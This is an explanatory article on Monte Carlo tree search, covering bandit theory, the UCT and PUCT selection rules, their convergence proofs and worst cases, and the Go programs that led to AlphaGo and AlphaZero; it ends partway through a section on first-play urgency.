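# Monte Carlo tree search guided by neural networks, from UCT to AlphaZero and after

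## Game trees, policies, values and simulated search

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move in a game by exploring many possible continuations, concentrating on the ones that look promising. Programmers of the board game Go adopted it from 2006 onward, and Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made it widely known. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five games to none, the first win by a program over a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo combined the search with neural networks that proposed moves and judged positions. In its successors, the search improves on the network's own choices, and the network learns from those improved choices.

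Monte Carlo tree search chooses moves in games that have too many possible continuations for a computer to list, such as chess and Go. In these games two players move in turn, both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The continuations from any position form a game tree, with positions as nodes and moves as edges. The root is the position in which the program must now move. A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game would find the best move, but a game with b legal moves per position and a length of d moves has roughly b^d continuations. Silver and colleagues give b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go, or about 10^123 and 10^360 sequences of moves.

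### Values, policies and two ways to shrink a search

A full search would compute the minimax value of a position, the result that the player to move can guarantee against the best possible replies. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. At the end of a game the rules fix the value; in every other position s,

M(s) = max over legal moves a of −M(s_a),

where s_a is the position after move a. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves at s_a, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. Working backward from the finished games fills in the whole tree.

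A policy p assigns a probability p(a|s) to each legal move a in position s. Its value function v_p(s) is the expected result for the player to move when both sides sample their moves from p until the game ends. This can differ from the minimax value, which is the result under perfect play, because p may give probability to poor moves.

Silver and colleagues distinguish two ways to make a search smaller. A program can reduce the depth by stopping early and using an estimate of the position's value in place of the tree below it. It can also reduce the breadth by considering only moves to which some policy gives a high probability. Looking four moves ahead in Go means about 3.9 billion sequences if the program considers all 250 moves at each turn, but only 10,000 if it considers ten. Both methods carry a risk, since the estimate may be wrong and the policy may leave out the move that matters.

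Alpha-beta search, the classical method, follows lines of play to a chosen depth, scores the positions there with an evaluation function, and passes the scores back up the tree by the minimax rule. It skips the remaining replies to a move as soon as one reply shows that the move is worse than an alternative already examined. This greatly reduces the work without changing the result.

Programs of this kind outplayed the human world champions in chess, checkers and othello, but not in Go, and the size of the tree was only part of the reason. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Rémi Coulom (2006) pointed out that Go on a small 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn, yet chess techniques still failed to produce a 9×9 player stronger than experienced humans. Programmers lacked a good evaluation function. Counting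 material is a useful guide in chess, but in Go a lead in territory often comes with a worse strategic position. In *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, Gelly and colleagues (2012) rated the best known evaluation functions at beginner level. Chess programs also stop their search at quiet positions, where no capture is pending. Coulom observed that Go has few quiet positions, because most stay volatile even when neither side can capture anything.

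In chess, where good evaluations exist, alpha-beta is still the leading method. The open-source engine Stockfish, which uses a neural network to score positions in an alpha-beta search, won its twelfth consecutive season of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

### Rollouts and the forced refutation

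When nobody can write a good evaluation function, a program can estimate a position's value by playing games to the end. A rollout is a fast game from the position to the end, with a simple policy, often uniformly random, choosing the moves for both sides. The average result over many rollouts estimates v_p and requires only the rules of the game. Randomness helps even in a game without chance. Gelly and colleagues explain that a fixed deterministic policy would produce the same continuation every time, mistakes included. They add that averaging over varied games reduces the effect of those mistakes and distinguishes positions that are easy to win from those that are hard to win.

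Silver and colleagues report that averaged rollouts gave superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble but only weak amateur play in Go. One cause is that rollouts estimate v_p, the value under the rollout policy, instead of the minimax value M. Suppose a player must choose between moves A and B. After A, the opponent has ten replies, of which nine lose at once for the opponent and one wins at once. After B, the opponent also has ten replies, and after any of them the player has two moves, one winning and one losing. Random rollouts win nine times in ten after A, for an average of +0.8, and half the time after B, for an average of 0. A program that chooses by these averages plays A and loses to any opponent who finds the one good reply. The minimax values are −1 for A and +1 for B. More rollouts do not help, because they only bring the averages closer to +0.8 and 0, which are the correct values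 for random players.

Such cases also arise in ordinary play. *A Problem Case for UCT* (Browne, 2013) examines a position from an actual game of Hex, in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Although the board was only 5×5, a search that merely averages rollouts failed completely on this position.

### The four steps of a simulation

The remedy is to keep the results in a tree and to let later simulations choose their moves by what earlier ones found. For each move a in each position s of this tree, the program stores the visit count N(s,a), which is the number of simulations that have passed through the move, and the sum W(s,a) of their evaluations. The action value is the average, Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a). Programs of the AlphaGo family also store a prior P(s,a), the probability that a neural network gives the move before any search. One simulation then has four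 steps:

1. Select. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest sum of Q(s,a) and a bonus that favours rarely visited moves, until it reaches a leaf, a position at the current edge of the tree.
2. Expand. It adds a new position to the tree, with all visit counts at zero.
3. Evaluate. It obtains a number for the leaf from a rollout, from an evaluation function, or, as in AlphaGo, from a mixture of both.
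4. Back up. It carries that number back along the path to the root, adding one to each visit count and the number to each sum, and it reverses the sign at every level because the players alternate.

Suppose the path has two moves, so the root player is to move again at the leaf, and the evaluation is +0.4 for that player. If the root move had nine visits and an average value of 0.10, it now has ten visits and an average of (0.9 + 0.4)/10 = 0.13. If the opponent's reply had three visits and an average of 0.20 from the opponent's side, it now has four visits and an average of (0.6 − 0.4)/4 = 0.05, so the next simulations are a little less likely to follow it.

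When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the root move with the most visits, which Silver and colleagues found less sensitive to outliers than the move with the highest average value. The two are usually the same move. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Go program Erica kept searching whenever they differed, which raised its winning rate against the program GNU Go from 47% to 55%. The survey also notes that many authors use "simulation" for the rollout alone, while others mean the whole pass through the tree.

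The name "Monte Carlo tree search" and the step-by-step growth of the tree come from Coulom's 2006 paper, though Coulom acknowledged a similar earlier algorithm by Chang, Fu and Marcus. Earlier Go programs built their trees in stages and kept only the best-looking moves after each stage, so one unlucky estimate could remove a good move for the rest of the search. Coulom's program Crazy Stone never reduced a move's chance of selection to zero. It began with only the root and added a position only when a simulated game passed through a node that an earlier one had visited, which kept memory use small. Because every simulated game updated the tree immediately, the program could stop at any time with a usable answer. Crazy Stone won 61% of its games against Indigo, a program with the older kind of tree, but only 36% against GNU Go, even with 16 minutes per game. Most of its losses to GNU Go came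 from tactics that were too deep for it.

In the example above, the tree corrects the mistake. After one visit to each reply to A, the refutation has a value of +1 for the opponent and the other nine replies have −1, so selection sends nearly all further simulations to the refutation. If 91 of the first 100 simulations through A go there, A's average is (9 − 91)/100 = −0.82. This is still above the true value of −1 because the average includes the nine early wins.

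To find a better way to combine simulation results, Coulom compared the average with the maximum over a position's moves, using 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's 9×9 games and measuring scores in points. After 128 simulations, the average was 3.3 points too low and the maximum was 37 points too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually the luckiest. The maximum became more accurate than the average only after many thousands of simulations. Crazy Stone used a blend of the two, but AlphaGo uses the plain average.

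The length of the lag depends on the game. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied traps, moves after which the opponent has a forced win within a few moves. They found traps in roughly 12% of the positions that grandmaster games had reached after 47 single moves, and argued that such sudden losses are very unlikely in Go, where territory decides the result. They then ran UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, on chess positions with traps. A trap in which the opponent wins in five moves should score −1. UCT gave one of them −0.066, against −0.056 for the move it rated best, so it scored a lost position almost the same as a sound one. Even when the search started inside the trap and visited ten times as many positions as minimax needed to find the win, its estimate for traps of this depth stayed above −0.15.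 UCT spent about 70% of its effort on lines deeper than the win itself. These programs had no trained network to guide them to the refutation, and the result applies mainly to rollout-era search in sharply tactical games.

### Fitted functions and the Elo scale

The evaluation step accepts any function that turns a position into a number, and a policy is likewise a function, from a position to a list of probabilities. For the search, a neural network is simply a way to obtain such functions: a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters θ that a programmer fits to examples by gradient descent. Suppose each example pairs a position s with the result z of a game that passed through it. The network's error on that example is (z − v_θ(s))². Gradient descent calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction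 that lowers it:

Δθ ∝ (z − v_θ(s)) · ∂v_θ(s)/∂θ.

After millions of such steps, the function predicts results well on positions like those in the examples, but it may be inaccurate on positions unlike them. A policy network learns the same way, except that each step raises the probability of the move in the example.

Researchers compare the resulting players on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. In the form set out in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), a paper from the international chess federation, the expected score of player A against player B is

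E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, or about three wins in four games, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91, odds of ten to one. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with a 79% chance of winning and with roughly one amateur rank in Go. Their printed formula has e where Elo's has 10, but only base 10 yields their 79%.

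The formula uses only rating differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. The AlphaGo team fixed theirs by assigning Fan Hui a published rating of 2,908. The curve's predictions can also be wrong. FIDE found that the results of chess games had drifted from its tables, and in March 2024 it revised its rating system to make them agree again.

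## The UCT rule for choosing which move to simulate

The size of the bonus in the selection step determines how the search divides its simulations between the move that looks best so far and moves that may look worse only because of bad luck. The standard formula comes from a simpler problem in statistics, with no opponent and no tree.

### The multi-armed bandit and UCB1

A gambler faces K slot machines. Machine i pays a random amount between 0 and 1, with an average μ_i that the gambler does not know. Each play gives information about one machine and uses up a turn that might have earned more at another. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, and its usual measure of success is regret, the total reward that the gambler loses by not always playing the best machine. If the best machine pays μ* on average and machine i falls short of it by Δ_i = μ* − μ_i, the regret after n plays is

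R_n = Σ_i Δ_i · E[T_i(n)],

where E[T_i(n)] is the expected number of plays of machine i.

If two machines pay 0.55 and 0.45 on average, a gambler who alternates between them loses an average of 0.1 on every second play, or 50,000 over a million plays. A gambler who tries each machine once and stays with the one that paid more will sometimes stay with the worse machine forever. Either way, regret grows in proportion to the number of plays. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for a large class of payoffs, no rule's regret can grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of plays.

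Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple rule whose regret stays logarithmic after any number of plays. The rule, UCB1, plays every machine once and from then on chooses the machine with the highest value of

x̄_i + √(2 ln t / s_i),

where x̄_i is the machine's average payoff so far, s_i is the number of times the gambler has played it, and t is the number of plays of all machines together.

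The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For s independent payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by a or more is at most exp(−2sa²). Setting a = √(2 ln t / s) turns this into exp(−4 ln t), which is t⁻⁴. After 20 plays, the chance that a machine's true mean lies above its score is at most 1 in 160,000. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", and the rule treats each machine as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. A machine can have a high score because it pays well or because the gambler has hardly tried it. Playing it either earns a good payoff or shrinks the bonus. The ln t term slowly raises the bonus of a neglected machine, so the gambler always eventually plays it again.

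The proof of the regret bound is short. UCB1 can prefer an inferior machine i to the best one only if one of the two averages has strayed from its mean by more than its bonus, or if the bonus of machine i still exceeds half the gap Δ_i. Hoeffding's inequality makes such stray averages so rare that they add only a small constant to the expected number of plays. The bonus falls to half the gap once machine i has had 8 ln n / Δ_i² plays. Hence

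E[T_i(n)] ≤ 8 ln n / Δ_i² + 1 + π²/3.

With payoffs of 0.55 and 0.45, the gambler plays the worse machine on average at most about 11,000 times in a million, and so loses at most about 1,100 instead of the 50,000 he would lose by splitting his plays evenly. For 10,000 plays the bound is about 7,400, which is no help because an even split would play the worse machine only 5,000 times. The guarantee is weak when the options are close and there are few trials, as is often the case when a Go program chooses between two good moves.

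### One bandit at every position

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed treating every position in a search tree as a separate bandit problem. The legal moves are the machines, and the payoff of a play is the result of the simulation that passes through the move. They called the method UCT, for UCB applied to trees. With N(s) as the number of simulations that have passed through position s, the program selects the move with the highest value of

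Q(s,a) + 2C_p √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)).

Setting the constant C_p to 1/√2 gives exactly the UCB1 bonus. An unvisited move has an infinite score, so the program tries every move in a position once before trying any twice.

The formula assumes results between 0 and 1, so a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. At the opponent's turns, the program scores moves from the opponent's side. If the root player wins 30% of the simulations after a reply, the formula uses an average of 0.70 for that reply. If results instead run from −1 to +1, the program reverses the sign, and the bonus must double because the range is twice as wide. Each side thus selects the moves that have worked best for it, and the simulations come to resemble a game between two players who both choose well.

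Suppose a position has had 20 visits, divided among three moves. Twice the natural logarithm of 20 is 5.99, which gives these scores:

| Move | Visits | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| B | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 0.35 | 1.73 | 2.08 |

The search simulates C next, even though it has the lowest average, because two visits give very little information about it. If that simulation ends in a loss, C's average drops to 0.23 and its score to 1.66, which is still the highest. After another loss, C's score is 1.42 and B's is 1.52, so the search simulates B. If the program stopped now, it would still play A, the move with the most visits.

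The value of C_p strongly affects which move the search chooses. With C_p = 0.1, the scores of A, B and C in the table become 0.70, 0.64 and 0.59, and the search would continue with A. Browne and colleagues note that programs need other values of C_p when results fall outside 0 to 1, or when they combine UCT with certain other techniques. Even for ordinary bandits, the UCB1 bonus is larger than it needs to be. Auer and colleagues tested UCB1-Tuned, a version whose bonus shrinks when a machine's payoffs vary little. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

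### Why payoffs inside a tree drift

The UCT rule minimizes regret, the reward lost by trying worse moves. Although a simulated loss wastes only time, regret matters in a tree because a position passes its average result up to its parent, and every simulation of a poor move pulls this average away from the value of the best move. If the results of each move had a fixed mean, the average would fall short by exactly the regret divided by the number of visits, n. Logarithmic regret would then mean a shortfall of order log(n)/n, which tends to zero.

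The results of a move do not have a fixed mean, however. Auer and colleagues' proof requires each slot machine's next payoff to have the same expected value, whatever has happened so far. In a tree, a move's payoff depends on the choices made further down, which change as the search gathers results. In the earlier example of the move with one hidden refutation, the average fell steeply once the search had found the right reply, as if a slot machine's payoffs had dropped while the gambler was playing it.

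Kocsis and Szepesvári dealt with this by allowing payoffs to drift under two conditions. Each move's expected average payoff must converge to a limit, and the average must rarely differ from its mean by more than a UCB1-style bonus with a suitable constant C_p. They showed that under these conditions UCB1 still selects an inferior move only a logarithmic number of times, apart from an initial period of unknown length. Each move also gets at least a constant times log n visits, so UCB1 never abandons one.

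They prove their main theorem by induction on the depth of the tree. One step before the end of the game, every position is an ordinary bandit problem. If the two conditions hold for all positions at one level, the positions above them choose mostly good moves, so their averages converge and the conditions hold one level higher. For a tree of depth D with the bonus multiplied by D, the theorem gives an error of order log(n)/n for the average at the root after n simulations. The probability of choosing a wrong move at the root tends to zero as a power of n.

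### A gap in the proof and a larger bonus

The induction requires a position's average to stay as close to its mean as an average of independent payoffs does, which is hard to prove. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the proof of this step applied a lemma for independent quantities to quantities that depend on each other. They concluded that the argument for the main theorem was incorrect as it stood.

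The flaw may be impossible to repair, because the claim appears to fail even for ordinary bandits. Suppose the best machine loses its first s plays, an event whose probability falls exponentially with s. UCB1 returns to it only when √(2 ln t / s) has grown large enough to outweigh the machine's poor average, and because of the logarithm, this takes a time that grows exponentially with s. The probability of a wait of length t therefore shrinks only as a power of t, but the proof needs it to shrink exponentially. Shah and colleagues cite a result by Audibert and colleagues that regret under UCB behaves this way, and a proof by Salomon and Audibert that no rule can do better unless it knows in advance how many plays it will have.

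Shah and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a power. In the simplest case, their bonus is proportional to

t^(1/4) / s^(1/2),

where t counts the visits to the position and s the visits to the move. At 20 visits this is close to the old bonus: t^(1/4) is 2.1, and √(2 ln t) is 2.4. At 10,000 visits the two numbers are 10 and 4.3, and at 100 million they are 100 and 6.1. The larger bonus brings the search back to neglected moves sooner. With it, the weaker kind of concentration that bandits really have is enough, and it passes from each level of the tree to the next.

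The resulting theorem covers a search to a fixed depth H with no chance events and bounded rewards, which are discounted by a factor γ below 1 at each step. If the function that evaluates the leaves is never wrong by more than ε₀, the expected error at the root is at most γ^H ε₀ plus a term of order n^(−1/2). That term shrinks more slowly than the log(n)/n of 2006. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to problems in which chance affects what follows an action. However, setting the constants in the bonus requires an estimate of the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is unknown in a real game.

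Later theoretical work has mostly accepted the correction. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann state in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) that logarithmic bonuses are not enough to prove convergence, and they use a power of the visit count instead. AlphaGo Zero's bonus also grows as a power of the visits to the position, although its designers did not derive it from this theory.

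The objection concerns the proof and the rate of convergence, and does not mean that UCT settles on wrong moves. As long as ln N(s) keeps growing, the search returns to every move repeatedly. In a finite tree with fixed results, each average must then approach its true value, starting from the end of the game and working up. How long this takes remains uncertain. *Agent-UCT* (2026), which adapts UCT to the design of workflows for AI agents, includes a lemma, verified by the proof checker Lean, that every move gets more than m visits after a number of choices that grows exponentially with m, no matter how the averages change during the search. For the UCB1 bonus and m = 10, that number is about 1.6 billion. This is a worst-case guarantee, and ordinary searches spread their visits far sooner.

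### Experiments on random game trees

Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on P-games, artificial two-player games in which the final position decides the winner by a count, as in Go. Each move by the first player has a random value between 0 and 127, and each move by the second player has one between −127 and 0, all hidden from the players. At the end, the program adds up the values of the moves played, and the first player wins if the sum is positive.

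They compared UCT, alpha-beta, plain Monte Carlo with uniformly random moves, and a Monte Carlo method that passed up the best result at each position instead of the average. They used trees with 2 moves per position and a depth of 20, and trees with 8 moves per position and a depth of 8. For each shape they generated 200 trees and ran each method 200 times per tree, counting how often it would choose a wrong move if it stopped after a given number of simulations.

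UCT's failure rate fell to zero after about as many leaf evaluations as alpha-beta needed to finish its search. UCT could be faster than alpha-beta when a small failure rate was acceptable. Plain Monte Carlo's failure rate leveled off at a significant value, because it averages the results of random play. Passing the best move's value up the tree did even worse within the budgets tested, although it would have found the right move eventually. Coulom's measurements in Go had already shown this weakness of using the maximum.

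In further experiments, Kocsis and Szepesvári varied the tree's depth from 4 to 20 and the number of moves from 2 to 8. The number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as B^(D/2) for B moves and depth D, as it does for alpha-beta. For two moves and depth 20, B^(D/2) is 1,024, while the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. For eight moves and depth 8, it is 4,096, while the tree has about 16.8 million leaves.

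The experiments replaced the theorem's bonus with one that shrinks with depth, because the games involve no chance. Instead of taking the square root of ln t / s, they raised it to a power that increases from 1/2 at the root of the tree towards 1 near the end of the game. The trees were small enough for alpha-beta to search completely, and P-games contain no deliberately misleading lines. The experiments show that averaging with selective search can find minimax moves efficiently when the averages roughly favour the better moves.

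### The D-chain

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree in which average rewards favor the wrong move. In this tree, now known as the D-chain, a single player can stop or continue at each of D steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing through all D steps gives 1. With D = 10, the player must refuse rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and seven smaller ones to receive 1.

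Until the search has reached the final reward, everything it has seen beyond a given step pays at least 1/D less than stopping there. UCT continues only when the difference in bonuses makes up for this. Let M be the number of simulations that have reached a step, and m the number that have continued from it. To continue once more, the search needs √(2 ln M / m) to be at least 1/D, which means

M ≥ e^(m / 2D²).

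With D = 10, a step from which 2,000 simulations have continued must have had at least 22,000 visits, and the step before it more than 10^47. At each further step towards the root, the required number of visits is again exponential in the previous one.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found an oversight in the original proof. Coquelin and Munos had started this calculation at the end of the chain, where m is only 1 or 2 and the exponential is barely above 1, so the inequality gives no useful bound. The corrected proof starts instead from the fact that stopping receives at least half of the visits while it looks better, so the visits at least double with each step towards the root. Once the count reaches 4D³, the exponential inequality applies for about D − 3 log₂ D − 3 further steps.

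Orseau and Munos also derived bounds for a bonus of the form t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) and for the selection rule of AlphaGo and its successors. For AlphaGo's rule they assumed that the network gives both moves the same prior. The table applies their formulas to a chain of 32 steps, with an exploration constant of 4 for AlphaGo's rule.

| Search rule | Visits needed at a step for m continuations | Simulations before the final reward, D = 32 |
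|---|---|---|
| UCT | e^(m/2D²) | 14 nested exponentials |
| Bonus t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) | (m/D²)² | at least 2^1,024 |
| AlphaGo's rule, equal priors | (m/2D)² | at least 2^524,288 |
| Breadth-first search | – | about 2^32 |

For UCT, just two of the fourteen exponentials produce a number with more than 10^24 digits. Breadth-first search, which lists every line in order of length, needs about 4 billion steps, which a computer can do easily. The bonus in the second row has the same form as the one for which Shah and colleagues proved convergence. Their error term is of order n^(−1/2), but its constants depend on the tree and are enormous on a D-chain.

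UCT can play well despite such bounds because the chain is an extreme construction, in which the evidence at each of the 32 steps misleads in the same direction. In many real trees, the positions below a good move are better on average than those below a bad one, so early results guide the search correctly. Coquelin and Munos report the common belief that UCT adapts to a tree's effective depth, so that if all lines below some level lead to the same result, it performs as if the tree ended there. Browne and colleagues describe artificial trees in which each position has one best move and every other move incurs a fixed penalty. On these trees, UCT clearly outperformed minimax search, and its advantage grew with depth.

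How much the failure matters also depends on the rewards. On the 32-step chain, UCT stops at once and collects 0.97 instead of 1. In a game that ends in a win or a loss, missing a long forced line can lose the game, as it does in the chess traps that Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied. The analysis of AlphaGo's rule assumed equal priors, which correspond to a network that has learned nothing about the chain. A network that strongly favoured the right move at every step would shorten the search, and one that favoured stopping would lengthen it.

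Safer rules can waste many simulations in ordinary trees. Coquelin and Munos analysed a version of UCT with much larger bonuses near the root, whose regret is of order 2^D √n even in the worst case. If one of the two moves at the root always led to 0 and the other always to 1, this version would still divide its simulations almost equally between them for a time that grows exponentially with D. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) presents a different kind of search that solves the chain in at most (D+1)·2^D steps, about 140 billion for D = 32. Go programmers kept the optimistic rule and worked on improving the averages.

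### Go programs from 2006 to 2015

MoGo, the first strong Go program to use UCT, appeared in 2006, the same year as the UCT paper. Sylvain Gelly and Yizao Wang built it with Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud. On a full-sized board, the plain UCT rule spreads its simulations too thinly. The first player has 361 possible moves and the opponent has 360 replies to each, so trying every reply once takes about 130,000 simulations. MoGo and its rivals needed a way to estimate a move's value before they had simulated it often.

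They found one by sharing statistics between positions. In Go, a point that is valuable now is often still valuable several moves later. If a player occupies a certain point late in a simulation and wins, this is some evidence for playing there at once. Programmers called this idea "all moves as first", and the version in MoGo had the name RAVE, for rapid action value estimation. For every position s, the program keeps a shared average Q̃(s,a) of all simulations through s in which the same player made move a at any later point. It then mixes this average with the ordinary action value:

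(1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · Q̃(s,a).

In one simple form, the weight α is (V − N(s,a))/V until the move has had V visits, and 0 after that. Suppose V is 100 and a move has won 4 of its own 10 simulations, while the shared average over 300 simulations is 0.58. Then α is 0.9 and the mixed value is 0.56. After 50 visits, the two averages count equally. The shared average is available early but is biased because it ignores when a move was played. A stone that saves a group now may be worthless five moves later. Letting the weight fall to zero removes this bias from the moves the search simulates most often.

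The other improvement was in the rollouts. Uniformly random games contain absurd moves, such as ignoring a threat to capture a large group. MoGo used a few simple rules to prevent the worst of these. If the opponent's last move threatened to capture stones, the rollout tried to save them. Otherwise it checked the eight points around that move for hand-written 3×3 patterns that typically call for a local answer. If no pattern matched, it looked for captures, and if there were none, it played at random. Browne and colleagues point out that such knowledge usually slows a program drastically, so it completes fewer simulations, but may make their results less variable. They report that by 2011 all the top Go programs with Monte Carlo tree search used game-specific knowledge, often as patterns.

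According to Browne and colleagues, MoGo reached dan level, the grade of a master, on the 9×9 board in 2008, and the program Fuego beat a top professional at that size in 2009. On the full 19×19 board, programs were still far below professionals in 2011 and could beat them only with a handicap, which lets the weaker side place several stones before the game starts. In March 2012 the program Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with a handicap of four stones, and a year later Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with the same handicap.

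By then the leading programs had supplemented hand-written patterns with predictors of strong human players' moves, which fitted weights to thousands of patterns and other simple features. The programs used the predictions both to narrow the search and to choose moves in rollouts. Silver and colleagues wrote that these programs played at a strong amateur level, and attributed this limit partly to the simplicity of the predictors, which only added up the weights of separate features.

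## Guiding the search with a policy network and a value network

UCT doesn't use predictions of which moves are good, so it spreads its simulations very thinly on a full-sized Go board. AlphaGo's selection rule includes a prior P(s,a) for each move, given by a policy network. This rule derives from a bandit problem in which the gambler gets a prediction about which arms are best before the first play. A second network, the value network, evaluates the leaves of the search tree.

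### A bandit with a predictor

Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, which appeared in a journal in 2011, assumed that a predictor gives each slot machine i a positive weight M_i before play begins, and that the weights add up to 1. The predictor may be wrong, so the gambler still has to explore. Rosin's rule, PUCB (for "predictor + UCB"), plays the machine with the highest value of

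x̄_i + √(3 ln t / 2s_i) − (2/M_i) · √(ln t / t).

The first two terms are UCB1 with a slightly smaller bonus. The third is a penalty that is large for machines with a low weight and shrinks for all machines as t grows. In the earlier position with 20 visits, if the predictor gives moves A, B and C weights of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the penalties are 2.6, 1.2 and 15.5. The weights almost entirely determine the choice, and the rule plays B. After a million plays the penalties are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15, and the averages matter far more.

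UCB1 begins by playing every machine once. Rosin's rule instead treats an untried machine's average as 1, subtracts the penalty, and skips the machine if the result is too low. He proved that the rule tries at most 1.61√n / M* different machines in n plays, where M* is the weight of the best machine. If the best of 361 machines has a weight of 0.65, the rule tries at most 24 of them in 100 plays, while UCB1 would try 100.

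The regret of the rule is at most

(17 / M*) · √(n ln n).

The corresponding worst-case bound for UCB1 grows with √K · √(n ln n), where K is the number of machines, and √K is 19 for 361 machines. Ignoring constant factors, the predictor improves the guarantee if it gives the best machine a weight above 1/19, or about 5%. A predictor that spreads its weight evenly makes the guarantee worse than no predictor, because 1/M* is then 361. Rosin also gave a variant that avoids this loss. The factor of 17 is loose, and even with M* = 0.65 the bound drops below the trivial limit of n only after about 6,000 plays.

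Rosin also considered how to choose the weights. If the predictor's output P_i is the true probability that machine i is the best one, the expected bound is smallest when the weights are proportional to √P_i. Probabilities of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05 then give weights of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.14. These weights are more even than the probabilities because a very low weight on a machine that turns out to be the best greatly increases the bound. Rosin had computer Go in mind, but he left open whether his rule would work in a full Go program.

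### The PUCT rule

AlphaGo's designers kept the idea and changed the formula. At each position, the program selects the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the move's average result so far. The constant c sets how much the search explores. P(s,a) is the prior, which here multiplies a bonus instead of determining a penalty. The sum under the square root, taken over all moves b, counts the earlier simulations through the position, so the bonuses of neglected moves grow as the search continues. The denominator reduces a move's bonus each time the search visits that move. The name PUCT combines "predictor" and "UCT".

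The table applies the rule to the same position with c = 1.5. The last column repeats the UCT scores from the previous section.

| Move | Visits | Average | Prior | Bonus | PUCT score | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| B | 6 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 2.08 |

UCT chose C here, but PUCT simulates B, which has a high prior and fewer visits than A. If B's average stays at 0.50, PUCT simulates B twelve times before A's score exceeds B's. If all three averages stay the same, PUCT does not simulate C again until the position has had about 160 visits.

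When all moves have the same average, the rule divides the visits roughly in proportion to the priors, since the bonuses are equal when 1 + N(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a). When the averages differ, a move with a higher average than the others gets more visits than its prior alone would give it.

PUCT's bonus is also almost inversely proportional to a move's visits, while UCT's is inversely proportional to their square root. As the position's total visits increase, PUCT's bonus grows with √N(s), much faster than UCT's, which grows with √(ln N(s)). Suppose a position has two moves, and the worse one has a prior of 0.05 and an average 0.1 lower than the other's. After 10,000 simulations, PUCT with c = 1.5 has given the worse move about 65 visits and UCT about 880. After 100 million, PUCT has given it about 7,500 and UCT about 3,600. A low prior saves many visits in searches of ordinary size,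 but the search still returns to the move if it runs long enough. The worst-case bounds in the previous section show how long that can take.

*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) treats AlphaGo's square root, which grows faster than UCB1's logarithm, as a heuristic departure from UCB1. It describes a 2020 rule, UCT-P, that adds the prior to UCB1 and keeps the logarithm. Programmers have mostly kept AlphaGo's version. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural tree search outside games, found that version was the most common selection rule in the work it surveyed.

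The right value of c depends on the scale of the results and on the program. The AlphaGo that played Fan Hui used c = 5 with results from −1 to +1. AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi, lets the constant grow slowly during the search. In the form that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) adopted for a chess engine,

c(s) = 2.5 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652).

This gives 2.54 after 800 visits, 3.2 after 20,000 and 6.4 after a million, so only very long searches notice the change.

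### The value of an unvisited move

PUCT needs a number for Q(s,a) even when a move has no visits to average. Programmers call this number the first-play urgency. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Its search set the first-play urgency to 0.

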